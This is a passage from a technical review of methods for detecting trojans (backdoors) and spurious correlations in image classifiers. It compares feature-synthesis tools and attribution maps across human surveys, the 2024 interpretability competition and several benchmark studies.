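Class-universal patches seem to have been harder to recognize than universal ones. Averaged over the nine tools, the scores were 43% for the universal patches (smiley and clownfish) and 24% for the class-universal ones (green star and strawberry). Each group had only two triggers, so the difference could come from the particular pictures and answer options.

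### Choosing between tools

Two similar tools could give very different results on the same trojan. The robust feature-level adversary and the finetuned generator both use an image generator to make patches, but they scored 98% and 1% respectively on the fork trojan, and 10% and 69% on the strawberry trojan. Casper and colleagues found it hard to predict which tool would work for which trojan and recommend using several together.

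The average scores only weakly support this advice. The combination beat the best single tool by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, but its results were more consistent. Excluding the style trojans, its lowest score was 35%, for the strawberry, whereas each individual tool scored 10% or less on at least one of the same eight trojans. An engineer doesn't know in advance which tool suits her network's flaw, so avoiding complete failures may matter more to her than a higher average.

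The combination also did worse on average than the best tool for each trojan. If participants had seen only that tool's pictures, their average score would have been about 72%. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the highest of nine scores partly reflects luck. Still, the combination often included useful pictures, and participants apparently had trouble telling which ones to trust.

### How multiple choice can mislead

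A tool can score well even when its pictures don't resemble the trigger. With TABOR's pictures, 45% of participants chose the right answer for the jellybean style, the best result of any tool for that trojan. Yet Casper and colleagues describe them as essentially random noise and suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than the alternatives. Participants had to choose something, so a useless picture could still lead many of them to the same option.

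The same effect can produce very low scores. If everyone had guessed at random, only about one score in a hundred would have been 5% or lower, but 26 of the 108 scores for single tools were that low. In those cases, the pictures led people away from the trigger. An engineer could be worse off with such pictures than with none, because she might spend her time investigating the wrong object.

Because people don't guess evenly, 12.5% is not quite the right baseline. A better one would come from showing people pictures made from a normal network for the same class, with the same options:

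effect of the trojan = P(right answer, trojaned network's pictures) − P(right answer, normal network's pictures)

Casper and colleagues did not survey anyone about pictures from a normal network. For the smiley trojan, 97% of people picked the right option, which is hard to attribute to coincidence. SNAFUE's pictures scored 34% for the same trojan, and it is less clear how much of that score comes from the trojan.

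The surveys also did not measure false alarms. Participants identified trojans in a network already known to be flawed, choosing from a list with no "none of these" option, so they never had to decide whether there was a trojan.

### CLIP as a substitute for people

Surveys cost money, so Casper and colleagues also tried an automatic test with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP converts each picture and each answer option into a list of numbers. The researchers measured how similar each picture's list was to each option's, then used a softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities for the eight options. A tool's score was the probability of the right answer, averaged over its ten pictures. For inner neurons, they instead used only the picture that CLIP classified most confidently.

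CLIP's average scores ranged from 6% to 21% across the nine tools, compared with 12% to 47% for people. CLIP might also have favored some options regardless of the pictures. For the sandwich, CLIP gave the right answer a probability above 60% with five of the tools, but only three tools led at least 30% of people to that answer. Casper and colleagues conclude that human trials remain the better standard for now.

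People recognized triggers that CLIP did not, so a low CLIP score does not show that a tool's pictures are useless. A tool could also get a high CLIP score by producing details that affect CLIP but mean nothing to a person.

### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then held a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and used the same trojaned network. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* offered $4,000 for a new method that beat the nine tools' combined score of 49%. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the twelve trojans, along with their code, and the organizers tested the submissions on 100 people.

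Casper and colleagues featured four entries in their report on the competition. The final ranking is on *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition page of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory.

Yun and colleagues came first and set a new record with RFLA-Gen2. They penalized patches that resembled the target class, ran the training several times, and selected the most effective patches. For natural features, they also checked whether the network classified the patch itself as one of the classes that the trojan made it confuse with the target class.

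FEUD, by Moore and colleagues, came second. It describes a rough patch in words and then redraws it. TextCAVs, which ranks words and produces no images, came third, and Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation, which uses a weak regularizer, came fourth.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, gives FEUD's score for each trojan. The table compares these scores with the 2023 scores for the nine tools together and paraphrases the description that FEUD generated for each rough patch.

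| Trigger | FEUD's description | FEUD | Nine tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | A yellow object with a face | 82% | 70% |
| Clownfish | A clownfish in water | 92% | 73% |
| Green star | A green, star-shaped object | 45% | 55% |
| Strawberry | Fruit with a bite taken out | 17% | 35% |
| Jaguar | A dog on grass with a toy | 13% | 12% |
| Elephant skin | A plate of food with bananas | 5% | 4% |
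| Jellybeans | A dog in a basket with a cake | 27% | 7% |
| Wood grain | Birds on a branch | 5% | 7% |
| Fork | A fork on a plate | 85% | 88% |
| Apple | A blue and green object in someone's hands | 3% | 94% |
| Sandwich | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% | 96% |
| Donut | Three donuts in a bag | 76% | 45% |

FEUD averaged about 45%, slightly below the record of 47% set by the robust feature-level adversary in 2023. TextCAVs and Prototype Generation ranked below FEUD, so RFLA-Gen2 was the only featured entry to beat that record.

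FEUD penalizes resemblance to the target class, but in two cases it seems to have found the class's ordinary features anyway. For the jaguar style, it described a dog, and the target class is a breed of dog. For elephant skin, it described food, and the target class is ice cream.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the two rounds of tests that several methods can help people rediscover patch and natural-feature trojans, but that style trojans are still hard to find. They could not tell whether current tools fail to bring out the styles or crowdworkers can't recognize them in the pictures.

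### TextCAVs and its lists of words

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, adapted TCAV, the concept-based method, so that it needs only a concept's name and no example images. Nicolson and colleagues trained a simple linear conversion, h, from CLIP's representation of an image to the one in the penultimate layer of the network under investigation. CLIP represents text and images in the same way, so the conversion also works for a word:

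v = h(CLIP("fork"))

The class scores are weighted sums of the activations in the penultimate layer. If w_c is the list of weights for class c, the network's sensitivity to the word is

S = w_c · v

A high value means activations like those for a fork would raise the score for the class. Once h is trained, testing another word takes no images and almost no work.

Many words get a high value for legitimate reasons. In an ordinary ImageNet network, the top words for "bullfrog" included "green frog" and "toad". For the competition, Nicolson therefore ranked words by the difference between the trojaned network and a normal one:

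S(trojaned network) − S(normal network)

A language model supplied the initial list by naming things similar to each ImageNet class. The ranking only includes words on the list, though users can add more at any time. TextCAVs therefore makes it easy to check many suspicions, but a person or a model still has to come up with them. The success of TextCAVs is not evidence for feature synthesis.

Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on a spurious correlation in chest X-rays. They trained one network on data that excluded every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with a collapsed lung had a device. They ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by how sensitive the network's prediction of a collapsed lung was to each one. Support devices were mentioned in 44 of the top 50 sentences, compared with 13 for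 a network trained on the full data.

This experiment left the labels unchanged, so it resembles the hospital-tag example more than a trojan does. It also suggests that an engineer could notice the problem without a second network, because all top five sentences for the flawed network were about devices. But she would need sentences that mention the signal. Radiologists routinely describe tubes and pacemakers, but they may never mention a hospital tag.

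### Four secret trojans

The network also contained four natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organizers kept secret until after the competition. Entrants could use any method to find the triggers but could submit only one guess per trojan. They had no list of options, so a correct guess is better evidence that they had identified the trigger than a correct answer in the survey.

Five teams submitted guesses: the four featured ones and Nguyen, who used SNAFUE. Each column heading gives a trigger, its target class and its success rate.

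| Method | Spoon → lawn mower (24.2%) | Carrot → drum (32.2%) | Chair → coho salmon (17.6%) | Potted plant → punching bag (40.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket (wrong) | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel (wrong) | White dog (wrong) | Boxing gloves (wrong) |

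Fifteen of the 20 guesses were correct. Four of the five teams were right about the chair, even though it changed the prediction less than a fifth of the time. The teams that used pictures, which excludes TextCAVs, got 11 of 16 right.

Some of the wrong guesses make sense given the target class. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. An ordinary network might well associate these things, so a tool can correctly show that boxing gloves raise the score for "punching bag" and still miss the trojan. The investigator has to work out which associations are abnormal.

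Prototype Generation came last among the featured entries in the survey, but its developers named three of the four secret triggers, as many as FEUD's developers did. People who know a tool well may get more from its pictures than survey participants do, but with only four trojans, one different guess would have changed the order.

### What the investigators already knew

In both the surveys and the competition, the investigators knew the target class. Suppose an engineer who didn't know it looked at pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. If the tool always exposed the trigger in the 16 trojaned classes, but pictures for 5% of the other classes also looked suspicious, she would have 16 real leads and about 49 false ones. The actual rate of false leads is unknown because the surveys did not include classes without a trojan.

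For class-universal trojans, the tools that insert patches also received the source class. The code that Moore and Shriver released for FEUD takes five user-supplied images showing typical features of the target class. Its default patch is 64 pixels square, the same size as the planted patches.

Reese and colleagues note that the competitors knew the twelve main triggers. The competitors could compare their pictures with the right answers while developing their methods, so their survey scores may be higher than they would be on unfamiliar trojans. The secret trojans are a better test in this respect. But competitors knew that each secret trigger was a natural object, and the four natural triggers they had already seen were a fork and three common foods. They could also test a guess by running photographs of carrots, for example, through the network.

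Only two of the five teams named all four secret trojans, and their methods, RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, could both compare the trojaned network with a normal one. RFLA-Gen2 included this comparison as part of the method. TextCAVs used it to produce the word lists for the main competition, but Nicolson and colleagues present the secret trojans as an example of interactive debugging, so a person may have found some of those triggers by trying out words. The other three teams did not report using a normal network. This suggests that the comparison helps, though five teams with different tools are too few to be sure.

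A normal network is especially useful for comparison here because the trojans came from finetuning an ordinary ImageNet network, so many of the differences between the trojaned network and another ordinary network would come from the trojans. An engineer whose network learned to rely on a hospital tag would rarely have a normal network to compare it with, because a second network trained on the same X-rays would probably learn to rely on the tag too.

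The choice of triggers may also have favored some tools. Casper and colleagues deliberately picked triggers that people would recognize, and in their announcement they told entrants to expect good results from methods that strongly restrict what a picture can look like. An image generator restricts pictures by favoring realistic objects, so it may do much worse on a flaw that doesn't look like an object, such as a scanner's faint signature.

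### Later work on recovering triggers

Recovering a trigger can help detect a trojan even if nobody can recognize the trigger. TrojAI, a program that began in 2020, tested methods for deciding whether a network contained a trojan. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the trojan, arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds. They also say that recovered triggers often lack identifiable features. FEUD was an attempt to make them easier to interpret.

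*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) uses a diffusion model, guided by the suspect classifier, to generate candidate triggers. Mirzaei argues that methods that search over individual pixels can't guarantee that what they find is more than an adversarial pattern. *DISTIL* needs no training data and makes no strong assumptions about what the trigger looks like.

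## Which family does better on the same flawed models?

Neither family is clearly better on the evidence so far. Two studies tested both on the same flawed networks. In 2022, Denain and Steinhardt scored four attribution methods and one form of synthesis with a single formula. Synthesis was better at detecting that a network had a trojan, and attribution was much better at identifying which images contained the trigger. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on their patch trojans and concluded that synthesis tools "do more with less", but they scored the two families on different tasks.

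### Sixteen attribution methods and an edge detector

Casper and colleagues tested attribution methods on the assumption that an engineer already has images with the trigger. They inserted patch triggers into 100 photographs from outside the target class and used 16 methods to make attribution maps of each photograph. They did this for a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, two convolutional networks with the same patch trojans. Ten of the methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, use gradients. The other six, including occlusion and LIME, alter parts of the input and record how the output changes.

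The correct answer for each photograph was a mask with 1 at every trigger pixel and 0 everywhere else. The score was the Pearson correlation between the map's values m_i and the mask's values t_i:

r = Σ(m_i − m̄)(t_i − t̄) / √[Σ(m_i − m̄)² · Σ(t_i − t̄)²]

Here m̄ and t̄ are averages over all pixels. The correlation is 1 if the map marks the whole trigger evenly and nothing else, and about 0 if the map is unrelated to the trigger's position.

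For comparison, the researchers also scored an edge detector, a program that marks abrupt changes in brightness. It does not use the network, so its output contains no information about the flaw. It can still score above zero because a picture of a smiley or a clownfish often has more edges than the scene around it. An attribution method that scores no better may be marking the trigger only because the trigger stands out visually.

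Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods beat it modestly on average: the plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling. Counting occlusion, five of the six methods that change the input beat it on average, but only one of the ten gradient methods did. Results were mixed for SHAP, which Sun and colleagues had found reliable on chest X-rays. Shapley value sampling beat the edge detector on average, but two faster approximations, KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP, did not.

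Casper and colleagues saw few signs of success in these results. Denain and Steinhardt read them more favorably, writing that most of the methods could roughly locate the trigger but failed to beat a simple baseline. Both can be right, because a map can show a person the right area and still have a low correlation.

### What the correlation rewards

Suppose a map marks only the outline of a trigger. A trigger in this benchmark covers 64 × 64 = 4,096 of the photograph's 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, or 8.2%. Its outline, one pixel wide, has 4 × 64 − 4 = 252 pixels, or 0.5% of the image. When a map gives the value 1 to some pixels inside the trigger and 0 to all others, the correlation simplifies to

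r = √[b(1 − t) / (t(1 − b))]

where b is the share of the image that the map marks and t is the share that the trigger covers. For the outline,

r = √[(0.0050 × 0.918) / (0.0816 × 0.995)] ≈ 0.24

Every marked pixel is correct, and anyone looking at the map would see a square exactly where the trigger is. The score is low because the map leaves out 94% of the trigger.

A blurry map can score much higher. If it marks a filled square 96 pixels wide with the trigger inside, the correlation is 0.63, even though more than half of the marked pixels are wrong. The measure is therefore biased toward methods that fill in whole regions over methods that draw fine detail. This may partly explain why occlusion, which scores whole squares at a time, did well and why so many gradient methods did badly.

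Comparing maps with the mask also assumes that the network uses the entire trigger. If the network had learned to recognize the smiley by its eyes and mouth alone, a perfect map would mark only those. If they covered 512 pixels, the map's correlation with the mask would be 0.34.

Another possible problem is that the maps in this test had signed values, from −1 to 1. If a map marked half of the trigger's pixels with 1 and the other half with −1, the halves would cancel and the correlation would be zero, even though the map had found the trigger exactly. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of signs. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels of trigger images with pixels from the clean originals, then checked how much of the trigger this removed and whether the trojan still worked.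 On all three of their image collections, gradient methods did better with absolute values than with signed ones.

### Pixels for one family, people for the other

The score for synthesis tools was the share of survey participants who picked the right trigger from eight options, rather than how well the output matched a mask. For patches, the best single tool reached 62%. That recognition rate and a correlation of 0.3 are on different scales, so comparing them can't establish which family did better.

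The claim that synthesis tools did it "with less" is better supported. Their users had no images of the trigger, while the attribution methods received 100. But the synthesis tools also received the target class and, for some trojans, the source class.

It would be hard to give attribution maps the same survey. An attribution map comes with the photograph it explains, and that photograph would contain a smiley. Most participants could probably pick the smiley without looking at the map. A fair test would have to measure what the map adds:

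effect of the map = P(right answer, photograph and map) − P(right answer, photograph alone)

Neither study measured which family does better on the same flawed models. Casper and colleagues argue that someone who has images of the trigger may learn as much from checking how the network classifies them as from attribution maps. They cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which attribution maps helped people less than example images did.

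### An earlier test with a different winner

*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) had already tested occlusion and six other attribution methods on 36 trojaned ImageNet networks, though Casper and colleagues knew of no earlier debugging test that included occlusion. In half of the networks, the trigger was a gray square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or at a random location. The other half had eight target classes each, with small triggers that differed in texture, color or shape.

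Lin and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle around the area that each map highlighted and compared it with the trigger's true rectangle. Their first measure, intersection over union (IOU), is the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover:

IOU = area(marked ∩ true) / area(marked ∪ true)

The outline map from the earlier example would have an IOU of about 1, because the smallest rectangle around the outline matches the trigger. The 96-pixel square would have an IOU of 0.44, even though its correlation is higher than the outline's.

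The other main measure, the recovering rate, is how often the network returned to the right class after the researchers replaced everything inside the marked rectangle with the same area of the original photograph. The table gives the results for gray squares 60 pixels wide at random locations, which are the most similar to the patches in the 2023 study.

| Method | ResNet-50: IOU | ResNet-50: recovering rate | VGG-16: IOU | VGG-16: recovering rate |
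|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.49 | 71% | 0.47 | 84% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.55 | 75% | 0.58 | 82% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 47% | 0.23 | 22% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 87% | 0.70 | 91% |
| Occlusion | 0.11 | 15% | 0.10 | 9% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 52% | 0.38 | 35% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 69% | 0.42 | 68% |

Occlusion, which clearly performed best in 2023, ranked last on both measures in both networks. Guided Grad-CAM ranked first, although in 2023 it did no better than an edge detector.

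Occlusion did better when the trigger was always in the corner, with an IOU of 0.54 for the largest squares in both networks. Lin and colleagues explain that the method moves its covering square in fixed steps, so it can easily miss the exact position of a trigger whose location varies. They used default settings throughout and note that other settings might have worked better. The type of trigger may also matter, because covering part of a plain gray square leaves a smaller gray square, which may be enough to set off the trojan.

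LIME had the best overall record on the recovering rate across all 36 networks, doing best in 8 of the 18 with one target class and 14 of the 18 with eight. But the recovering rate favors large rectangles, since replacing the entire photograph would always remove the trigger. When the triggers differed in shape and were in the corner, LIME had a recovering rate of 100% in all three types of network but an IOU of only 0.17 or 0.18. For a trigger 20 pixels wide, that IOU corresponds to a marked square about 48 pixels wide, in which an engineer would easily find the trigger.

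Lin and colleagues conclude that six of the seven methods failed to highlight the trigger completely. Many of the incomplete maps would still have directed a person to the corner containing the trigger. Complete highlighting matters more for automatic repair, because a few trigger pixels left in the image can be enough to cause the wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues criticize this earlier test for not guaranteeing that only the trigger caused the change in prediction, and for using a measure that is insensitive to detail. In their own comparison of nine methods, gradient methods tended to do best, and the integrated gradients family was the most consistent across image collections. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM generally did worse. They left out occlusion and LIME, which they consider unreliable and slow, so their results don't settle the disagreement about occlusion. They also found that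 a method's ranking depends on the test's settings, including whether the map explains the raw class score or the softmax probability.

### One formula for both families

Denain and Steinhardt asked whether a flawed network's pictures look different from those of normal networks. This comparison uses no masks and applies to any method that produces a picture.

They trained 12 normal ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting points. They compared these with 24 anomalous networks, ten of which had been changed so drastically that most lost accuracy on ordinary images. The other 14 had subtler anomalies:

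- **Trojans:** Six networks had a trigger that made them give a chosen wrong answer.
- **Spurious index:** Four networks trained on photographs with the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner. The share of photographs with a number was 10%, 30%, 50% or 100%.
- **Missing class:** Three networks trained without any images of one class, such as backpacks.
- **Blurred faces:** One network trained on photographs in which all faces were blurred.

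Let z be the picture that a method produces from the suspect network for an image x, and let z_1 to z_n be the pictures it produces from the n normal networks for the same image. The anomaly score is

A = [(1/n) Σ_i d(z, z_i)] / [(2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)]

The top of the fraction is the average distance from the suspect's picture to the normal ones, and the bottom is the average distance between two normal pictures. The distance d is LPIPS, which runs both pictures through a separate network and compares the activations. It matches people's judgments of similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does.

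For example, if three normal networks' maps of one photograph are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15 apart, the average distance between them is 0.20. If the suspect's map is 0.30, 0.24 and 0.36 away from those maps, its average distance is 0.30 and the suspect's anomaly score is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Scoring each normal network against the other two in the same way gives 1.125, 0.875 and 1.0. The suspect counts as anomalous because its score is higher than all three.

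Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 ordinary ImageNet images and flagged a network if its average was higher than that of every normal network. Dividing by the distance between normal networks provides the baseline that Adebayo and colleagues' comparison of clean images lacked.

The synthesis method in the study was the caricature, which exaggerates what one layer of the network responds to in an image. The attribution methods were guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM.

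### Telling that a network is flawed

All five methods flagged nearly all of the drastically changed networks. The table gives the number of subtler anomalies that each one flagged.

| Method | Trojans (of 6) | Spurious index (of 4) | Missing class (of 3) | Blurred faces (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
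| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures found every trojan but only one of the four networks with a spurious index, while integrated gradients found one trojan and all four spurious correlations. The test images were ordinary photographs without triggers or printed numbers, so both methods picked up side effects of the flaws. The result for integrated gradients fits Cardozo and colleagues' finding that attribution maps can contain signs of a spurious correlation even when the spurious feature is absent from the image.

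A single detection is weak evidence here, because a thirteenth normal network put through the same test would have roughly a 1 in 13 chance of getting the highest score and counting as anomalous. The one trojan that integrated gradients flagged could therefore be luck, and so could the one spurious index that caricatures flagged. Detecting six out of six or four out of four is much less likely to be luck.

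These two results held when Denain and Steinhardt repeated the analysis with two other versions of the distance. Caricatures flagged five of the six trojans with one version and all six with the other, and integrated gradients flagged all four spurious correlations with both. Guided backpropagation was less stable. It flagged four trojans in the original analysis, but only one with one of the other versions and five with the other.

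Caricatures had an advantage, because the researchers made them for seven layers and averaged the scores, while each attribution method produced one picture per image. With the main distance measure, no single layer's caricatures flagged all six trojans, and those from two layers flagged none.

Work on automatic comparisons has continued with attribution maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) presents a quantitative audit that works with any attribution method and replaces the inspection of individual images. One reason for replacing inspection, according to the paper, is that people can't see some cues. For example, a network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan even when a person can't.

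### Telling which images are affected

Denain and Steinhardt also tested localization, which here means finding the affected images rather than the affected pixels. For each anomaly, they measured how well the anomaly score separated 40 ordinary images from 40 on which the flawed network behaves unusually, such as images with the trigger. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With groups this small, anything between 0.4 and 0.6 could be chance.

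| Method | Trojans | Spurious index | Missing class | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.69–0.80 | 0.43–0.69 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94–0.99 | 0.42–0.85 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.95–0.99 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.40–0.74 | 0.79 |
| Caricatures, by layer | 0.37–0.93 | 0.39–0.77 | 0.32–0.67 | 0.28–0.82 |

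For trojans, the attribution methods were nearly perfect, while caricatures reached 0.7, the researchers' threshold for acceptable performance, in only 10 of 42 layer-trojan combinations. Half of those came from the deepest layer, where scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.93. That layer had flagged none of the trojaned networks from ordinary images.

The attribution methods' success with trojans is less impressive than it looks, because each map explained whichever class its own network predicted. On an image with the trigger, the trojaned network predicts the target class and the normal networks usually predict the true one, so we would expect their maps to differ. Anyone with 12 normal networks could find these images just by comparing the predicted labels. Caricatures didn't have this advantage because they don't depend on the predicted class.

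The scores for blurred faces need similar caution. The affected images were all photographs of harmonicas with faces in them, while the ordinary ones came from all classes, so some of the difference in scores might come from the subject of the photographs and not from the flaw.

Lin and colleagues found that most attribution methods fail on trojans. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that the trojans in that study were more sophisticated, but the tasks also differed. Lin and colleagues required a map to cover the trigger, whereas Denain and Steinhardt required it only to look unusual.

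Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy. The normal networks were almost identical in design, and half of the trojans came from altering 30% to 50% of the training images. They therefore regard a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it. The clearest result is therefore that neither family detected the missing classes or the blurred faces using ordinary images.

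### How well caricatures represent synthesis

Each caricature starts from a given image, so caricatures can't test the main argument for synthesis, which is that it can show a trigger missing from the engineer's images. Denain and Steinhardt suggest methods that need no input image as a subject for future work. The comparison also did not include the tools that helped people most in the 2023 survey.

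One could apply the anomaly score formula to synthesis methods with little change. One would synthesize a picture for "bullfrog" from the suspect network and from each of 12 normal ones, then compute the score from those pictures. This would show whether the trojan had altered the picture, but not whether a person could recognize a smiley in it. Repeating this for every class would also test how often synthesis raises a false alarm.

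The TrojAI program came closer to a direct comparison of working detectors, because its teams submitted them for testing on the same hidden sets of models. Trigger inversion, a relative of synthesis, arguably did best there, but attribution also had some success. A team at Boston University trained a classifier to recognize trojaned models from their attributions, and it reached an AUC of up to 0.99 in a round where the models being tested were trained to detect malicious PDF files. Reese and colleagues caution that such results depend heavily on the baseline chosen for integrated gradients, and that the approach may not work for tasks such as locating objects in images, where triggers usually leave no clear sign in the attributions.

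## Why do the two families fail on different flaws?

An attribution map divides one image's score among its parts, while a synthesis tool searches for an image with a high score. One family can therefore clearly reveal a flaw that the other misses. A toy network with two inputs is enough to show when this happens. Later theorems and experiments have documented the complications that real networks add.

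### A network with two inputs

Suppose the score for Grade 2 depends on two numbers between 0 and 1. One is a, the amount of genuine evidence of arthritis in a knee X-ray. The other is t, which measures how clearly a hospital tag shows. The score is

s = 2a + 6·max(0, t − 0.5)

The tag has no effect until t reaches 0.5, after which the score climbs steeply. Full evidence of arthritis adds 2 points and a full tag adds 3, so the network relies on the tag more than on the knee.

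The table gives the gradient and the integrated gradients for four versions of the same film. The baseline for integrated gradients is a = 0, t = 0.

| Film | Score | Gradient, evidence | Gradient, tag | Integrated gradients, evidence | Integrated gradients, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag (a = 1, t = 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Faint tag (a = 1, t = 0.4) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Clearer tag (a = 1, t = 0.6) | 2.6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 |
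| Full tag (a = 1, t = 1) | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

On the fully tagged film, integrated gradients assign the tag 3 of the 5 points, which is what it contributed. On the clean film, both methods correctly assign it nothing, because a missing tag contributed nothing to the score. But the engineer wants to know what could raise the score on other films, and the map shows only what contributed to the score on this one.

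SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, barely helps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, t exceeds 0.5 in about 0.6% of the copies of a clean film. The tag's average gradient is then about 0.04, compared with 2 for the evidence.

A different baseline would help. If the baseline is a film with a full tag, integrated gradients give the missing tag −3 points on the clean film. But the engineer would have to know about the tag to choose that baseline. SHAP uses the training data as its baseline, so it could include tagged films even if she didn't know about the tag. If a fifth of the training films had a full tag and the rest had none, the missing tag would get −0.6 points on average. But she would need those training films, and if she had them, she could also look at the tagged ones directly.

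The gradient is zero on the clean film only because the response to the tag starts out flat. If the tag's contribution were 3t, the gradient for the tag would be 3 even on a clean film. This could be why Birchfield's gradient maps sometimes peaked in an empty corner where a marker would have been.

Synthesis, by contrast, can show the engineer a tag that none of her films contain. A search that starts at t = 0.7 increases both inputs until a = 1 and t = 1, and the tag appears. A search that starts at t = 0.3 never changes t, because the gradient with respect to t is zero there, and it stops at a score of 2. If the starting values of t were spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of all runs would find the tag, and five runs would have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. The odds are probably worse in a real search, because a random starting picture rarely looks like half a tag, though a real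 network may respond slightly to fragments of a tag, which would give the search a gradient to follow.

### When the picture has limited room

So far, the search could maximize both inputs at once. A real picture has limited space, and a patch has even less. A simple way to represent this is a budget:

a + t ≤ 1

The highest-scoring picture now contains only the tag. It scores 3, compared with 2 for a picture containing only the evidence. An even split scores just 1, because t = 0.5 is still on the flat stretch. The search therefore finds the tag if it starts in the right place.

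Now let the weight on the genuine evidence be w instead of 2. If w exceeds 3, the highest-scoring picture contains only genuine evidence, so it no longer shows the flaw. The flaw is as serious as before, since adding a tag to any film still raises its score by 3. Whether synthesis reveals a signal depends on how strong the signal is compared with the other features of the class.

Tagade and Rumbelow, who developed Prototype Generation, described this pattern in the 2024 competition, where strong natural features tended to hide the trojans. They write in Casper and colleagues' report on the competition that capturing trojans reliably would probably take larger batches of images and careful tuning of the term that rewards variety, which may make their method hard to use at scale.

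The two-input network suggests why variety matters. With w = 4, runs that start with t above 0.5 still end at the tag, with a score of 3, and the others end at the genuine evidence, with a score of 4. An engineer who looked at every result would see the tag, but she would miss it if she kept only the highest-scoring pictures. Casper and colleagues kept only each tool's ten best-scoring pictures per trojan, so they may have discarded lower-scoring pictures that revealed the trojan.

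Other remedies change the objective. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 penalize resemblance to the target class, which in effect lowers w. If w is 4, a penalty of 2 on full evidence makes the tag the better choice again. Subtracting a normal network's score is more thorough, because the genuine evidence cancels whatever its weight, leaving only the tag's contribution. Both remedies need outside information about what the class should look like. If that information came from tagged films, the penalty would suppress the tag too.

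### Where a signal is and what it is

On an image that contains the spurious signal, an attribution map shows which area the score comes from, but not which property of that area matters. A synthesized picture suggests what the signal looks like, but it doesn't show which of the engineer's films contain it or how much it affected their scores.

Knowing a signal's location is most useful when the signal covers few pixels. Suppose the 3 points come from a tag that covers 500 pixels of a 224 by 224 film, and the 2 points for genuine evidence come from 2,000 pixels around the joint. If each feature's points are spread evenly over its pixels, a tag pixel gets 0.006 and a joint pixel gets 0.001, so the tag stands out. If the 3 points come instead from a faint texture that covers all 50,176 pixels, each pixel gets only 0.00006 from the texture. Every number on the map would still be correct, but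 the map would show a bright joint on a dim background, and the engineer would probably conclude that the network was looking at the right thing, although most of the score came from the texture.

Real maps are less accurate than those in the two-input example, where a network that ignored tags would give them zero attribution. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that this does not happen with real networks. They trained networks on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

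The networks trained on the uneven version did rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods on every test image, with and without a watermark, and divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. Even for networks trained without watermarks, the methods assigned a high share of the attribution to the watermark.

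Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly mark whatever stands out in the image. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, and they marked the watermark much less when the researchers reversed the brightness coding so that bright areas had small values. One of the methods they tested, with the same settings, was the one a well-known 2019 study had used to show that a network recognized horses by a photographer's watermark. That network may well have relied on the watermark, but the map was weaker evidence of this than it seemed.

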